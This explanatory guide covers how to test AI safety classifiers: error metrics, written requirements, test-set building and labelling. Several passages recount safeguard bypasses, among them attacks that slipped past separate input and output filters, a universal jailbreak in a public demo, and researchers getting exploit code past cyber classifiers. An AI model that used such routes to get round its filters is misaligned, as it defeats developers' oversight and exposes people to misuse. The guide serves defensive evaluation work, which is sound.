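# How to test whether an AI safety classifier works, and when to retire it

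## What a safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier, or filter, automatically checks the inputs or outputs of an AI model and flags whatever a policy forbids. Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is not reliable, so they add a filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's filters as smaller AI systems that detect when somebody asks its Fable 5 model for a restricted biology task, or when the model produces a harmful output. Like an email spam filter, a safety classifier can make two kinds of error. It can stop something harmless or let something harmful through.

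Testing a filter means counting those two errors. This is difficult because forbidden requests are rare and some of the people who send them try hard to look like ordinary users.

A block by the filter is also different from a refusal by the model. Anthropic notes in its developer guide for Fable 5 that both reach a customer's software under the label "refusal", and that another field names the classifier that fired. Anyone who counts refusals without reading that field is counting the filter's blocks and the model's refusals together.

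### Where a filter sits and what follows a flag

An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the model's answer without the request. Anthropic once used the two together, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that got past both because neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own. The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then checks the answer in context as the model writes it.

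A filter can also read the protected model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on its way to each word. Developers usually train a linear probe, a very small classifier, on those numbers. The model has to compute them anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Anthropic's Claude models rate each conversation right after responding. This stretches the definition, since the filter and the protected model are no longer separate, but its errors are counted the same way.

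When a model browses the web or uses other software, the input includes more than what the user types. The filter described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) scans user messages, calls to external tools and the final output. Anthropic likewise tells users on its help page for Opus 5 that the checks cover everything the model reads, so text the user didn't write can trigger a flag.

After a classifier flags a request, the service chooses separately how to respond. It can refuse, or it can fall back, which means sending the request to a less capable model. For example, when a biology classifier fires on Fable 5, Opus 5 answers instead. OpenAI adds human review by specialists in biological threats, bans accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. A service may also only record the flag. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve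 harmful activity* reports that self-assessment marks conversations for later investigation and blocks nothing, while other safeguards block in real time. Anthropic had already planned real-time guards and offline monitoring as separate layers in its 2025 report on deployment safeguards.

A count of false alarms means little unless we know what each one leads to. If a false alarm only creates a log entry, a reviewer loses a few minutes. If it leads to a refusal, a user doesn't get an answer, and if it leads to a ban, they may lose their account.

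### From a score to four outcomes

Most filters produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the owner picks a threshold above which the filter flags content. Llama Guard 3, an openly available filter, assigns probabilities to "safe" and "unsafe". *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on monitoring such classifiers, uses it with a threshold of 0.5.

A classifier's owner can set the threshold elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set thresholds so that the filter flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. OpenAI chose a threshold for its biology classifier at which the filter caught at least 95% of biology-related content. Anthropic's rule fixes the burden on users and lets the detection rate vary, while OpenAI's does the reverse.

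Once a threshold is set, every exchange (one user request together with the model's response, read in context) ends in one of four ways. The running example is an invented filter that checks 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are forbidden. It catches 90 of those and misses 10. It also flags about 1,000 exchanges that the policy permits and passes the rest.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
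|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 90 (caught) | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Permitted | about 1,000 (false positives) | about 998,900 (rightly passed) | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

On a real service, the owner knows only the bottom row of this table, because the filter logs only its own decisions. Filling in the rest requires a grader, a person or model that decides whether an exchange was forbidden. The 10 misses are the hardest cell to fill in because the filter didn't flag them.

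### The basic measures

Five ratios come out of the table. They differ mainly in what stands below the line, which is where most confusion about them begins.

| Measure | Formula | Invented filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | forbidden exchanges ÷ all exchanges | 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Recall | forbidden exchanges flagged ÷ all forbidden exchanges | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | permitted exchanges flagged ÷ all permitted exchanges | 1,000 ÷ 999,900 ≈ 0.1% |
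| Flag rate | all exchanges flagged ÷ all exchanges | 1,090 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.11% |
| Precision | forbidden exchanges flagged ÷ all exchanges flagged | 90 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 8% |

So the filter catches nine in ten forbidden exchanges, but about eleven of every twelve exchanges it flags are allowed. This is because a tenth of a percent of the nearly one million allowed exchanges is far more than ninety percent of the hundred forbidden ones. Precision would change if the share of forbidden traffic changed, even with the same filter. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, therefore measures precision on test sets balanced between harmful and harmless text and also computes it at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. The invented service's prevalence is a hundredth of the lowest of these.

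Precision can also make a filter look better than it is. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for filters, warns that a filter may reach high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content. If the invented filter flagged only one exchange a day, and that exchange was forbidden, its precision would be 100% and its recall 1%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is an even worse guide. The invented filter is about 99.9% accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the same traffic. Accuracy also depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless cases in the test. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier to detect nuclear-weapons conversations. Anthropic reported 94.8% detection, no false positives and 96.2% overall accuracy on hundreds of synthetic prompts. Those three figures are consistent only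 if nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, a mix unlike any public chatbot's traffic.

The flag rate is practical because measuring it needs no grader. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system in shadow deployment, where the filter runs on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. When forbidden exchanges are rare, nearly all flags are false positives, so a low flag rate limits the burden on users. But it doesn't measure misses. Anthropic's August 2026 update to the Fable 5 biology filter cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. A filter that had stopped working would have cut them by more, so the drop alone can't show that the filter still catches harmful exchanges. Anthropic says it also verified that the retrained classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research biology, which is evidence about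 misses.

Rates with the same name can measure different things. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) uses "flag rate" for the share of 647 requests that a filter flags. Since all 647 are harmful, this is recall, as defined in the table above. OpenAI's biology classifier selects conversations about biology, most of them harmless, for a second and more careful check. Its precision of 0.737 is the share of flagged content that concerns biology, so it is not comparable with the 8% figure.

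Error rates also depend on who or what decided which conversations were harmful. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, at a 1% false positive rate. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both miss. A 1% false positive rate would produce about 10,000 false positives in a million conversations, which seems tolerable for a review queue sorted by priority but hard to defend for a filter that refuses requests.

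### Three claims that need separate evidence

"The filter works" can mean that it sorts ordinary traffic correctly (the sorting claim), that it withstands people trying to defeat it (the robustness claim), or that having it reduces harm (the harm claim). Every number given so far for the invented filter concerns the sorting claim.

The claim that a classifier sorts conversations correctly needs evidence from live traffic. Anthropic's nuclear classifier had no false positives on synthetic prompts, but on live traffic, during a period of news from the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A later step that summarised several flagged conversations together identified the ones about news as harmless.

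A filter can be robust and still be bad at separating harmful exchanges from harmless ones. One that flagged every exchange would be impossible to get past, but useless. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that 183 people attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single prompting strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of them found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless queries to be practical.

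Good sorting isn't evidence of robustness either. The hypothetical filter's 90% recall is an average over all the forbidden requests sent that day, and many of the senders may not have tried to disguise theirs. Someone who finds a phrasing that gets through can reuse it, and their chance of getting past the filter is then closer to 100% than to 10%.

Anthropic tested the improved version of its system on separate material for each claim. To test robustness, it wrote 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, and the share that succeeded fell from 86% without the filter to 4.4% with it. To test sorting, it used 5,000 real conversations, in which the refusal rate rose by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant in a sample of that size. An increase that small could still matter at scale. If the figure is in percentage points, a true rise of that size would mean 3,800 more refusals a day in a system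 that handles a million exchanges daily.

The 4.4% success rate for a fixed list of attacks doesn't establish that the system is robust, because a determined attacker needs only one attack that works. In a public demo that followed, 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on a version of the system that guarded eight questions about chemical weapons. One entry got detailed answers to all eight with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

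People outside the company care most about the harm claim, but neither kind of test establishes it. OpenAI's system card shows how easily the claims can be confused. Under the heading "Robustness", it asserts that users cannot cause severe harm by the routes in its threat model while the safeguards are in place, but its tests measure recall, precision and resistance to expert attackers. Inferring from those results that users cannot cause severe harm requires further assumptions about who the attackers are and what they would still lack.

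One such assumption is that the model would have answered the requests the filter caught. Karne argues that catching a request the model would refuse anyway adds nothing. He sampled an open model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, eight times on each harmful request to learn which ones it would answer, then ran seven filters on the same requests, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Every filter caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The factor was largest for Llama Guard 3, which caught 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. The requests came from public benchmarks rather than live traffic, so the size of the gap on a real service is unknown, but the argument still applies. If the model behind the invented filter would have refused 70 of the 90 caught requests by itself, the filter prevents only 20 answers a day,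 even though its recall is still 90%.

Evidence of robustness, too, has to be translated into an estimate of risk. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, sets out a complete argument that a developer's safeguards keep risk low. In red-teaming, people try to defeat the safeguards so that the developer learns of the weaknesses first, but this only provides an estimate of how much effort evasion takes. The developer then has to feed that estimate into a separate "uplift model" to draw a conclusion about risk. A hundred hours of work might deter a curious amateur but not a state laboratory.

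A filter may also reduce harm even though it classifies poorly, and its owner may choose this deliberately. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and it knew the block would produce many false positives. The filter's poor precision did not mean it was failing at the job Anthropic had given it.

A filter's measured quality also doesn't help on traffic where the filter does not act. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, from Anthropic's risk report, that a setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging for roughly 50,000 people working through outside vendors, who generated about 133 million exchanges. Whatever its recall, the filter stopped none of the forbidden requests among them, and reviewers had no record of which exchanges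 it would have flagged.

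## Stating what the filter is supposed to do

Nobody can test the claim "our filter blocks dangerous requests", because no result would contradict it. If the filter lets a request through, its owner can say the request wasn't dangerous, and if it blocks a student's homework, the owner can say the homework looked risky. A testable claim is one that results could show to be false, and the owner has to write it down before seeing any results.

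### From a policy sentence to a requirement

Most owners start from a usage policy, which sets rules for users. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows how to turn such a rule into a duty for the developer. For example, "Users are not allowed to use the model for malicious cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from using the model for malicious cyberattacks". The institute adds that the developer should name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes.

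Taken literally, the rewritten sentence means the filter has failed the first time anyone gets any help with an attack. No filter will meet that standard. The owner still has five things to decide.

One thing to define is the content the filter covers. For example, Anthropic puts scam emails with no malware attached outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, so a scam email of that kind that passes them is not a miss. Without a written boundary, two graders could count the same email differently.

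The owner also has to say which attackers the claim covers. Clymer and colleagues define a novice attacker as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count a misuse attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. The exact figures are debatable, but they let a developer recruit testers at least as capable as the attacker in the claim. They also exclude a state laboratory from the claim.

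The same filter can pass or fail on the same data depending on whether the requirement is about messages, exchanges, sessions or accounts. The invented filter catches 90% of forbidden exchanges. Suppose one account sends ten forbidden requests and the filter's misses are independent of one another. The chance that at least one request gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The chance that the filter flags at least one is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, which is practically certain. The filter is therefore poor at preventing a persistent user from ever getting an answer, but very good at detecting that user. Misses aren't independent once somebody has found a phrasing that works, so both figures make the filter look better than it is.

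The action a filter takes also limits which requirements it can meet. A filter that only writes to a log can meet a requirement to detect misuse, but not one to prevent it.

The last thing to specify is how much error the owner will tolerate. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) asks which metrics a developer should use and what thresholds on them match a given level of risk, because a result can settle whether to deploy only once these are set. A filter needs limits on both misses and false positives, because it could meet a limit on misses alone by flagging everything, or a limit on false positives alone by flagging nothing.

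### The UK institute's five steps

Writing the requirement is the first of five steps in the AI Security Institute's procedure. It prevents the owner from deciding what counts as success after the results are in.

The developer next writes a safeguards plan, which lists every safeguard against misuse. System safeguards, such as filters, stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model. Access safeguards keep attackers off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. Without this list, an owner may credit the filter with stopping requests that the model would have refused anyway, or test a set-up that some customers don't have. The plan would need a separate entry for the contractors whose traffic ran with Anthropic's biology filters switched off. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological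 Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends judging safeguards separately for each major deployment configuration, since one model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

In the third step, the developer gathers evidence. The institute mentions red-teaming the whole system or single parts, testing on existing datasets, and running automated attacks. It wants outsiders to collect some of this evidence or check what the developer collected. This guards against a case that rests entirely on one test designed and graded by the developer's own staff.

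The fourth step is to reassess the filter regularly, because people find new jailbreaks after launch and an earlier pass may no longer hold. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a hypothetical developer keeps its red team working after launch and has to act before the estimated risk crosses a fixed threshold. Since repairs take time, the developer must forecast the risk a month ahead, a period Clymer and colleagues chose arbitrarily to represent the repair time.

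A reassessment should cover every requirement, including those with no reported problems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company retrained a classifier after Amazon researchers got past the model's cyber safeguards. The new version blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Retesting only the attack would have missed this increase in false positives.

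Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are enough, and writes a justification that outsiders can criticise. The institute would like developers to publish it, with redactions if necessary. This step ensures that somebody has to act on the results. The same written requirement can later be the basis for repairing or retiring the filter.

The institute's paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template that turns the procedure into a list of concrete questions for developers. If several companies answer the same questions, a reader can compare their answers and see which questions a company left blank. The template can't supply the tolerances, which depend on how much harm a miss would do, so the filter's owner has to argue for them.

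### Anthropic's four cyber categories

In July 2026 Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't stop, along with a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The account sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended action |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
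| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, patching, log analysis, reverse engineering of malware | Allow |

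The prohibited category contains some things defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an attack can evade antivirus software. Anthropic prohibits them because attackers gain much more from them than defenders do. In the high-risk category, legitimate and criminal work can look identical, differing in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A classifier that reads only text can't check either. Anthropic blocks the whole category for now, which gives graders a rule they can apply without knowing who the user is.

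A test can show whether the classifier fails on these two categories. For example, a ransomware request that gets through is a miss. A test can't do the same for the low-risk category, because Anthropic doesn't say how large "a large fraction" is. A classifier that flagged 30% of such requests and one that flagged 80% would both fit the description.

The boundary between the two dual-use categories also moves. Finding a given vulnerability is high-risk while only Fable 5 can do it, and becomes low-risk once other widely available models can. A test case labelled in July might need a new label in October even if nobody has changed the filter or the policy.

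The Amazon bypass shows how much can depend on such a boundary. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models could do all of this and concluded that the technique had reached only routine defensive work. That is a reasonable argument about harm. But the list Anthropic published in July makes an exception for what other models can do only for finding vulnerabilities. It classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, with no such exception. A grader working from the list could fairly label the demonstration a miss.

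### OpenAI's biological taxonomy and its claims

OpenAI began its July 2025 specification for ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code, with two ways someone might cause harm, which it identified with outside biosecurity experts. The model might help a novice obtain or make a known biological threat and deploy it, or help an expert create, modify and deploy one.

The resulting taxonomy has three main categories. Biological weaponization covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders. High-risk dual use covers any help that meaningfully advances the design, modification, spread or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent, even if the user is developing a vaccine. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that wouldn't directly enable laboratory work.

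The difference between high and low risk here is how much an answer helps, so a grader has to read the answer as well as the question. OpenAI concedes that experts don't fully agree on where to draw the lines. The lines also depend on the customer. Under a planned trusted-access programme, vetted researchers would get detailed dual-use answers, while weaponization would stay blocked for everyone. Blocking the same dual-use exchange would then be correct for a member of the public but a false positive for a vetted laboratory.

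OpenAI makes separate claims about robustness and enforcement. The robustness claim is that users cannot cause severe harm. The enforcement claim is that if the safeguards fail and a harmful answer reaches a user, OpenAI will detect the misuse and respond before it leads to severe harm. (A further claim, about access control, concerns theft of a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.) Separating robustness from enforcement is useful because enforcement acts on accounts rather than individual exchanges. OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent probing, so a ban may still help after the filter has missed several requests.

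As worded, however, the enforcement claim fails only once severe harm has happened. A useful requirement would fail much earlier, for example if staff took longer than a week to ban an offending account. OpenAI did test the process by sending two days of red-team traffic through it. The process queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned them all. That is encouraging, but people assigned to attack a system are probably easier to notice than somebody who asks one careful question a week.

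In the card, OpenAI reports 96% recall for its biology classifier, just above the required 95%. For the second check, which decides whether the content is dangerous, it reports 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision on deliberately difficult examples. It gives no required minimum for either figure, so a reader can't tell whether 83.8% recall was a pass.

### How a safety margin complicates scoring

A safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that the owner sets the filter to flag so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. It also expects the margin to limit the harm from some jailbreaks, because one that gets slightly past the filter may reach only material that was harmless anyway.

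This makes it unclear what counts as an error. A filter that flags a harmless request inside the margin goes against the policy, which permits the request, but does what its owner set it to do. Anthropic is inconsistent on this point. In its August post on biology, it first describes false positives as flags on content outside the classifier's scope, and later as flags on very low-risk requests inside the safety margin. In the cyber specification, Anthropic states that the classifiers are not intended to block benign uses, and in the same sentence attributes any such blocks to the margin.

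The two ways of counting can give very different results for the invented filter. Suppose the owner has defined a margin in writing, 800 of the permitted exchanges each day fall inside it, and the filter flags 700 of those 800.

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 90 | 10 |
| Permitted, inside the margin | 700 | 100 |
| Permitted, outside the margin | 300 | 998,800 |

When scored against the policy, the filter still makes 1,000 false positives a day, and its precision is about 8%. When scored against its setting, it makes 300, and its precision is 790 ÷ 1,090, or about 72%. Recall falls from 90% to 790 ÷ 900, or about 88%, because the 100 margin exchanges the filter let through now count as misses.

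Owners should report both counts. The policy count measures the effect on users, who get worse answers to harmless questions whether or not the owner planned it. The setting count shows whether the classifier is working as designed. An engineer who sees only the figure of 1,000 can't tell a cautious filter from a broken one. The owner also needs both counts to choose a remedy, because accepting a narrower margin would remove the 700, but the 300 call for a better classifier.

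An owner who publishes only the setting count can also improve it without changing the filter. If the owner declared after the test that all 1,000 flags had been inside the margin, the error count would fall to zero, but users would notice no difference. The owner therefore has to define the margin in writing, with examples, before the test, just as for the forbidden content.

### A worked example

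Suppose the owner of the invented filter begins with the claim that it "blocks dangerous biology questions".

The owner first replaces the word "dangerous". Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so the topic alone doesn't show whether a question is dangerous. The owner instead uses OpenAI's weaponization and high-risk dual-use categories, and explicitly adds toxins because OpenAI's high-risk dual-use category covers only self-replicating agents. "Questions" becomes "exchanges", because a harmless-looking question can draw out a harmful answer. "Blocks" becomes "flags, after which the service sends the request to a less capable model before the user sees an answer". The claim covers everyone on the public service, and the owner will write a separate one for vetted researchers. The margin consists of practical questions about growing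 harmless laboratory microbes, since some of the techniques also work on dangerous ones.

With tolerances added, the requirement for ordinary traffic over any 30 days reads:

- The filter flags at least 85% of forbidden exchanges.
- It flags no more than 0.15% of all permitted exchanges.
- It flags no more than 0.05% of permitted exchanges outside the margin.

On the figures above, the filter passes with 90%, 0.10% and 0.03%. If it missed 20 of the 100 forbidden exchanges a day, it would fail the first line. A filter that flagged everything would fail the other two.

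The owner still has to justify the 85%, which lets through 15 forbidden exchanges a day, or 450 in 30 days. That might be tolerable if 450 curious people each got one fragment, but it would be much worse if one person got all 450. The owner therefore also requires that at least 95% of accounts that send ten or more forbidden requests in 30 days reach a human reviewer within 24 hours of the tenth request.

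Neither requirement covers somebody who studies the filter in order to defeat it. The owner therefore also requires that none of ten red-teamers, given the resources of a novice as Clymer and colleagues define one, find a universal jailbreak in 80 hours of work each. The requirement should include the number of testers as well as the hours, because a hundred people may find a jailbreak that ten would miss.

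## Building and labelling the test set

To check the invented filter against its written requirement, the owner needs a set of exchanges already labelled as forbidden or permitted. The owner measures recall on the forbidden exchanges and the false positive rate on the permitted ones, so both figures depend on where the exchanges came from and how carefully people labelled them.

### Where the exchanges come from

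The service's own logs are the most realistic source of test cases. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production filter with a separate test set for each type of threat, built from real traffic. The defensive team added harmless cases where the traffic contained too few.

Logs are a poor source of forbidden exchanges. A random sample contains hardly any, and an owner who looks among the filter's flags will find only the ones it caught. Recall measured on those would be 100% however bad the filter was. The owner has to find forbidden exchanges another way, such as through user reports, investigations of suspicious accounts or a search with a different classifier. Some may already have been removed. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of public exchanges with the Grok chatbot on X, gives its toxicity rate as a lower bound because X may have removed the worst content before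 the researchers collected the data.

An owner with no traffic yet can use public chat logs, but their users aren't typical. One such log, WildChat, contains conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free use of a chatbot. *WildChat* (2024) notes that the chatbot was hosted on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, so many users probably work in IT, and that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted toxic conversations. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, adds that users may have preferred WildChat for sensitive or disallowed tasks. This fits the figures in *ShareChat* (2025), where OpenAI's moderation filter rated 6.05% of user messages in WildChat as toxic, against 3.08% in another public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 2.9% in ShareChat's own log. A false positive rate measured on WildChat may not hold for a service used by biology students,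 who write less code and ask more about pathogens.

Synthetic prompts are cheap to generate and can cover categories that almost never appear in traffic, but they include only the kinds of attack that the generating model produces. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic tests alone can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of cases. The way researchers clean synthetic data can also make a test too easy. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a benchmark of 63,431 queries about attacks on AI agents, seven models voted on each item, and the researchers discarded items on which neither "risky" nor "benign" got four votes. Seven clear votes always give one side at least four, so this rule removes only items on which some models gave no clear verdict. A stricter rule, such as requiring all seven to agree, would remove most borderline cases, which are the hardest for filters to classify.

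Saved red-team attempts show what skilled and motivated people try, so recall measured on them can't be used to estimate recall on ordinary forbidden requests. The attempts also become outdated, because people wrote them to beat the filter running at the time.

The last source is harmless text written to look harmful. XSTest, a public test set, contains prompts that use alarming words innocently, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A filter that reacts to single words will wrongly flag them. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a 4.8% false positive rate on XSTest for its own filter. Another set, NotInject, varies the number of suspicious words in each harmless prompt. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite filter wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Each group has only about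 113 prompts, so this is a rise from 2 errors to 12, but it suggests that the filter is reacting to the suspicious words.

Deliberately difficult harmless prompts are useful for diagnosis but misleading as an estimate of the burden on users. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares the share of harmful prompts a filter blocks with the share of harmless prompts it blocks. For one text filter, the gap between the two shares was 87 percentage points when the harmless prompts were ordinary and 22 points when they were deliberately difficult.

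### Sampling the two parts separately

One exchange in 10,000 on the invented service is forbidden. Reviewers would have to read about five million exchanges to find 500 forbidden ones by random sampling. The owner therefore collects the forbidden exchanges for the test set deliberately and draws the permitted ones at random from traffic.

Precision measured on the combined set can't be used to estimate precision on live traffic, because forbidden exchanges are much rarer there. Suppose the set holds 500 forbidden and 20,000 permitted exchanges. With 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, the filter flags 450 forbidden exchanges and 20 permitted ones, so its precision on the set is 96%. On live traffic where 1 in 10,000 exchanges is forbidden, its precision is about 8%. The owner has to measure recall on the forbidden exchanges and the false positive rate on the permitted ones, then calculate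 precision from those rates and the real prevalence.

The invented owner's test set looks like this:

| Part | Source | Exchanges | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, undisguised | Written by biologists, or found in logs without using the filter | 500 | Recall on ordinary misuse |
| Forbidden, disguised | Saved red-team attempts | 500 | Recall on known attacks |
| Permitted, typical | Random sample of traffic | 20,000 | False positive rate |
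| Permitted, in the safety margin | Practical questions about growing harmless microbes | 500 | Whether the margin works as set |
| Permitted, alarming words | Written by staff | 500 | Which words trigger the filter |

If a classifier's true recall is 90%, the recall measured on 500 exchanges will usually be within about 2.6 points of the true value, which is close enough to check the required 85%. With only 50 exchanges, the margin would be more than 8 points either way, so a classifier could easily pass by luck.

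When the forbidden and permitted items come from different sources, a classifier can score well by recognising the style of each source. This could happen if all the forbidden items are short English sentences written by staff and all the permitted ones are long, untidy conversations from real users. *TRACE* could have this problem, because its harmless prompts come from WildChat and its harmful ones come from a different dataset, in which ten attack techniques were applied to them. Matching the two sets for language, length and topic reduces the risk.

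The permitted part of the test set can also reveal faults other than misclassification. In the experiments for *0%, 45%, or 99%*, requests sent as images never reached two text-only filters, so the filters blocked none of the 100 harmful requests and none of the 200 harmless ones. The harmful requests alone would have suggested only that the filters had terrible recall.

The owner should also run the permitted items through the protected model with the filter off, to measure how many false refusals the filter adds. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts any harmless prompt that gets no answer as a false refusal. With a filter on, the false refusal rate was 26% on one set of 100 harmless prompts and 35% on 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a public set. The unfiltered model already refused 8% and 16%, so the filter added nearly the same amount on both, 18 points on the first set and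 19 on the second.

### Keeping test items out of training

A filter can do well on exchanges it saw in training and still do badly on new ones. A random split can hide this, because one red-teamer will often submit dozens of versions of the same trick, and some will end up in training and others in the test. Cunningham and colleagues tested on about 7,000 red-team exchanges, all from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train a classifier. An owner can likewise hold out whole accounts from the logs, or every synthetic prompt made from the same template.

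Test data can also leak into a system's design through tuning. Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the scores from pairs of classifiers, choosing for each pair the weight that allowed the fewest successful attacks in the test set. That favours the combined systems slightly. Equal weights did almost as well for the best combination, so the effect was probably small in that case, but a separate tuning set would have removed the doubt. Using test data to make design choices is a form of data snooping. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a catalogue of ten such pitfalls, including biased sampling and inaccurate labels, which its compilers found to be widespread in papers at leading security conferences.

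The test set becomes less useful each time engineers study the classifier's misses and retrain it to fix them, because those items become training data. The owner should keep one part of the test set that engineers never see and replace the rest as they use it up.

Exchanges that recent filters got wrong are the obvious replacements for existing test items, but people should relabel them first, because they contain more than their share of labelling mistakes. When an item is mislabelled, a filter that classifies it correctly is scored as wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents this problem in image recognition, where researchers often build difficult tests from images that models misclassify. Nobody seems to have measured the effect for safety filters, but the mechanism is the same.

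### Labelling

Labellers need written guidelines that state what to judge and give examples from both sides of each boundary. In BeaverTails, a public dataset, people judged each question together with its answer, so a harmful question followed by a refusal can count as safe. Many other datasets call the same question unsafe. *CourtGuard* (2026) lists this mismatch, differing categories and borderline items among the main reasons labels flip between benchmarks. *Safety-Flag* (2026) converts the labels in seven benchmarks to "flag" or "don't flag", but keeps each benchmark's meaning of "unsafe" because the benchmarks don't share a policy. An owner who borrows public items should relabel them under the filter's own policy.

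At least two people should label each forbidden candidate independently. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 model outputs using guidelines that defined four labels, one of them "ambiguous". More than one annotator labelled each output in a subset, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. *Aegis2.0* (2025) used twelve annotators, collected at least three labels per item and audited 10–15% of each batch, but agreement still reached only about 74%.

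Careless work probably doesn't explain all of that disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models labelling the same BeaverTails items conflicted on 10–20% of them, and argues that people would probably conflict more often. The policy is vague about some of these items. When two labellers of the invented filter's exchanges disagree about whether an answer meaningfully helps somebody grow a pathogen, a third general reviewer would only be guessing too. A biologist should decide and write down the reason, and the owner should add the case to the guidelines. If biologists disagree too, the item should stay in the set with its own label, because deleting such items would raise the score without improving the filter. The owner can report recall with and without them.

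### Checking a model used as grader

Reading more than 20,000 exchanges is expensive, so owners often have a language model do most of the labelling. People then label a sample, and the owners compare the two sets of labels.

The percentage of matching labels can be misleading because some matches occur by chance. If a model and an expert each labelled 85% of items harmful at random, they would still agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If the two agree on 83% of items, kappa is (0.83 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.33. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots acting as counsellors, two domain experts judged 100 dialogues without knowing the grading model's verdicts. The model's agreement with them was 78–87%, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39. Kappa for the IndicSafe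 grader was 0.64.

How good a grader needs to be depends on how well people agree with each other. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), model graders scoring models' written reasoning matched human scores exactly 84.7% of the time, while pairs of humans matched 80.9% of the time. The sample had only 80 items, so the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the model graders did worse than people. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes a stricter comparison. Three people scored 150 responses without knowing which model wrote them or how the grader had scored them. The researchers then left out one person at a time and compared both that person's scores and the grader's with the average of the other two people's scores.

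Hiding the grader's verdict from the labellers is essential, because seeing it pulls them towards agreeing with it, which makes the measured agreement look better than it should. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), on systems that recommend products and films, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the model's verdict.

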